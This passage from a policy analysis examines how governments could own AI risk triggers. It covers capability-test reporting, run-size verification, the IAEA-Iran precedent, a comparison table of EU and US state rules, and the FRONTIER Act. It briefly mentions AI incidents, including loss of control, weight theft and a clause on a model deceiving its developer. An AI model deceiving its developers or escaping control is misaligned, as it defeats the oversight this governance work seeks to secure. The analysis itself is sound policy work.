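A developer might report truthfully that its model scored 48% on a weapons test for which the trigger is 50%. Before accepting this, officials would want to know how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were off and whether the testers stopped early. Without a right to ask, they have to accept the score as reported, and the trigger fails in the borderline cases where it matters. The time a company takes to answer counts as review time, so 30 days is far too long for an urgent question. Two or three days would be reasonable,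 since the company already has the records.

The monitor also needs a way to check reported run sizes, such as access to cloud bills or power records. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the run-size trigger by reporting a number just below the threshold.

Finally, the monitor must be free to warn those who would need to respond, such as a health agency that could prepare for a pathogen or a hosting company that could block an AI agent. The Defense Production Act and California's law protect company information in ways that could slow a warning. Lawmakers could let the monitor share its conclusion at once with anyone who needs to respond, while keeping the method, the test questions and the company's trade secrets confidential.

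#### A right the company cannot withdraw

Every trigger depends on companies continuing to report when the news is bad, so they must not be able to opt out. Putting the duty in law helps, but Iran's case shows that a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran could not return to the old declaration rule without the IAEA's agreement. Fifteen years later, the IAEA's board was still calling the new rule "a legal obligation for Iran" (IAEA, 2025).

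On July 2, 2025, after the US and Israel bombed its nuclear sites, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with IAEA inspectors (IAEA, 2025). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on November 19 that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Nobody outside Iran could account for its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the previous quarter, the only inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

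A government has much more power over a company on its own territory than the IAEA has over a country. It can fine the company, search its offices or order it to stop. It may also lose less information when a developer refuses an inspection, because it can still question the developer's cloud providers, chip suppliers and employees. These advantages depend on a statute that gives someone the power to use them, and they would not help if the government stopped asking, as it did in 2025.

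### How the present rules score

The table compares the list with the rules in force or about to take effect. "Partly" means the entitlement covers only some cases or often arrives too late. "If offered" means the company decides whether to offer it.

| Entitlement | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of planned runs | Mostly | No | No | If offered |
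| Updates during training | Unclear | No | No | If offered |
| Dangerous-capability results | Partly | Partly | Partly | If offered |
| Internal deployment | Partly | Partly | Partly | If offered |
| Incidents and near misses | Incidents only | A few incidents | A few incidents | Demanded, but without a statute |
| Follow-up questions | Yes | Through the attorney general | Through the attorney general | If offered |
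| Means of checking | Yes | Weak | Weak | If offered |
| Freedom to pass on a warning | Partly | Partly | Yes, within government | Partly |
| Company cannot withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Illinois would do slightly better than New York on checking once its audits begin in 2028.

The EU comes closest to being able to own a trigger. It could own the run-size trigger if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe and the run doesn't finish too quickly. Its powers to ask questions and inspect models are also strong enough for the weapons trigger, but officials may not learn there is anything to ask about until the model is on sale.

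California and New York can't yet own any of the four triggers. Their laws bind the companies, but officials get too little information or get it too late. Federal scientists have tested unreleased models with the safeguards off, which produced the best evidence for a weapons trigger that any government is known to have. But the companies aren't bound to provide that evidence and could stop next week.

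No government could reliably own the research-automation trigger. This is the most worrying gap because automation could also shorten the time available to respond to the other three triggers.

#### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would fill some of these gaps. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and registrations, write rules, and license independent organizations to verify companies' work. Triggers could then have a named owner. The summary's definition of an incident includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control, with no stated requirement that anyone be hurt first. But the clause on deceiving the developer keeps the exception for designed evaluations, an exception that caused much uncertainty in the Hugging Face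 case.

The bill would let members of the public report incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that it leaves out the whistleblower protections in the earlier Great American AI Act, so an employee could lose their job for sending a warning. The bill would also override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so a weak federal rule could leave officials with less than they have now.

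Congress hasn't moved quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Is the list too long, or too short?

Some people would replace most of the list with public transparency, which doesn't depend on one agency's competence or on a president's willingness to keep asking. Thousands of researchers can read a published report, and rivals can learn from it too. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, which might have stayed in a government file if it had been confidential.

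This is a good reason to publish as much as possible, but publication can't replace the list. Some of the information is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and public reports tend to appear only when a model is released. Publishing a report also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Transparency works best as a check on the monitor, which could publish how often a trigger was met.

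Another worry is that early duties will fix bad measures in law. This is half of the evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe, and the worry is reasonable because compute thresholds go out of date quickly.

The nuclear rules support both sides of this argument. The 180-day rule gave inspectors too little time, and it still lasted from 1976 until the early 1990s. But the IAEA replaced it without renegotiating a treaty, because the deadline was in a set of technical arrangements that national legislatures don't have to ratify. Iran accepted the new version by an exchange of letters.

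That flexibility weakened the rule's legal force. Iran's treaty-level agreement required it only to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's legal adviser therefore found it hard to call Iran's return to the 180-day rule a breach of the agreement itself, even though Iran was breaking the technical arrangements. AI laws should instead put the duty to report a run before it starts in the statute, where a company can't dispute it, and set the number of operations that triggers the duty in a rule that officials can change every year.

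The most serious objection is that information is of little use to a monitor that has no power to act. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* says governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly, as well as better information. Some senators seem to agree. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

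The IAEA's experience also supports this objection. Its board can report a country to the Security Council, but according to the legal adviser, a finding of non-compliance "does not function as a trigger for any obligatory action by the Board". The board decides what to do each time, so it may not respond even when inspectors meet every deadline.

The delay condition is harder to meet when the monitor cannot order a pause itself. In the 29-day run, an EU-style notice arrives on day 17 and a seven-day review ends on day 24, which leaves five days to order a pause. A monitor without that power has to persuade a minister, a court or a legislature in that time, and few governments settle a dispute with a large company that fast.

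A monitor without such powers can still own a trigger if it can carry out the agreed response alone, for example by opening a review, demanding answers or warning another agency. It should not promise to stop a training run. If the response has to be a pause, the law should name the official who can order one and require a decision within a set time after the monitor's warning.
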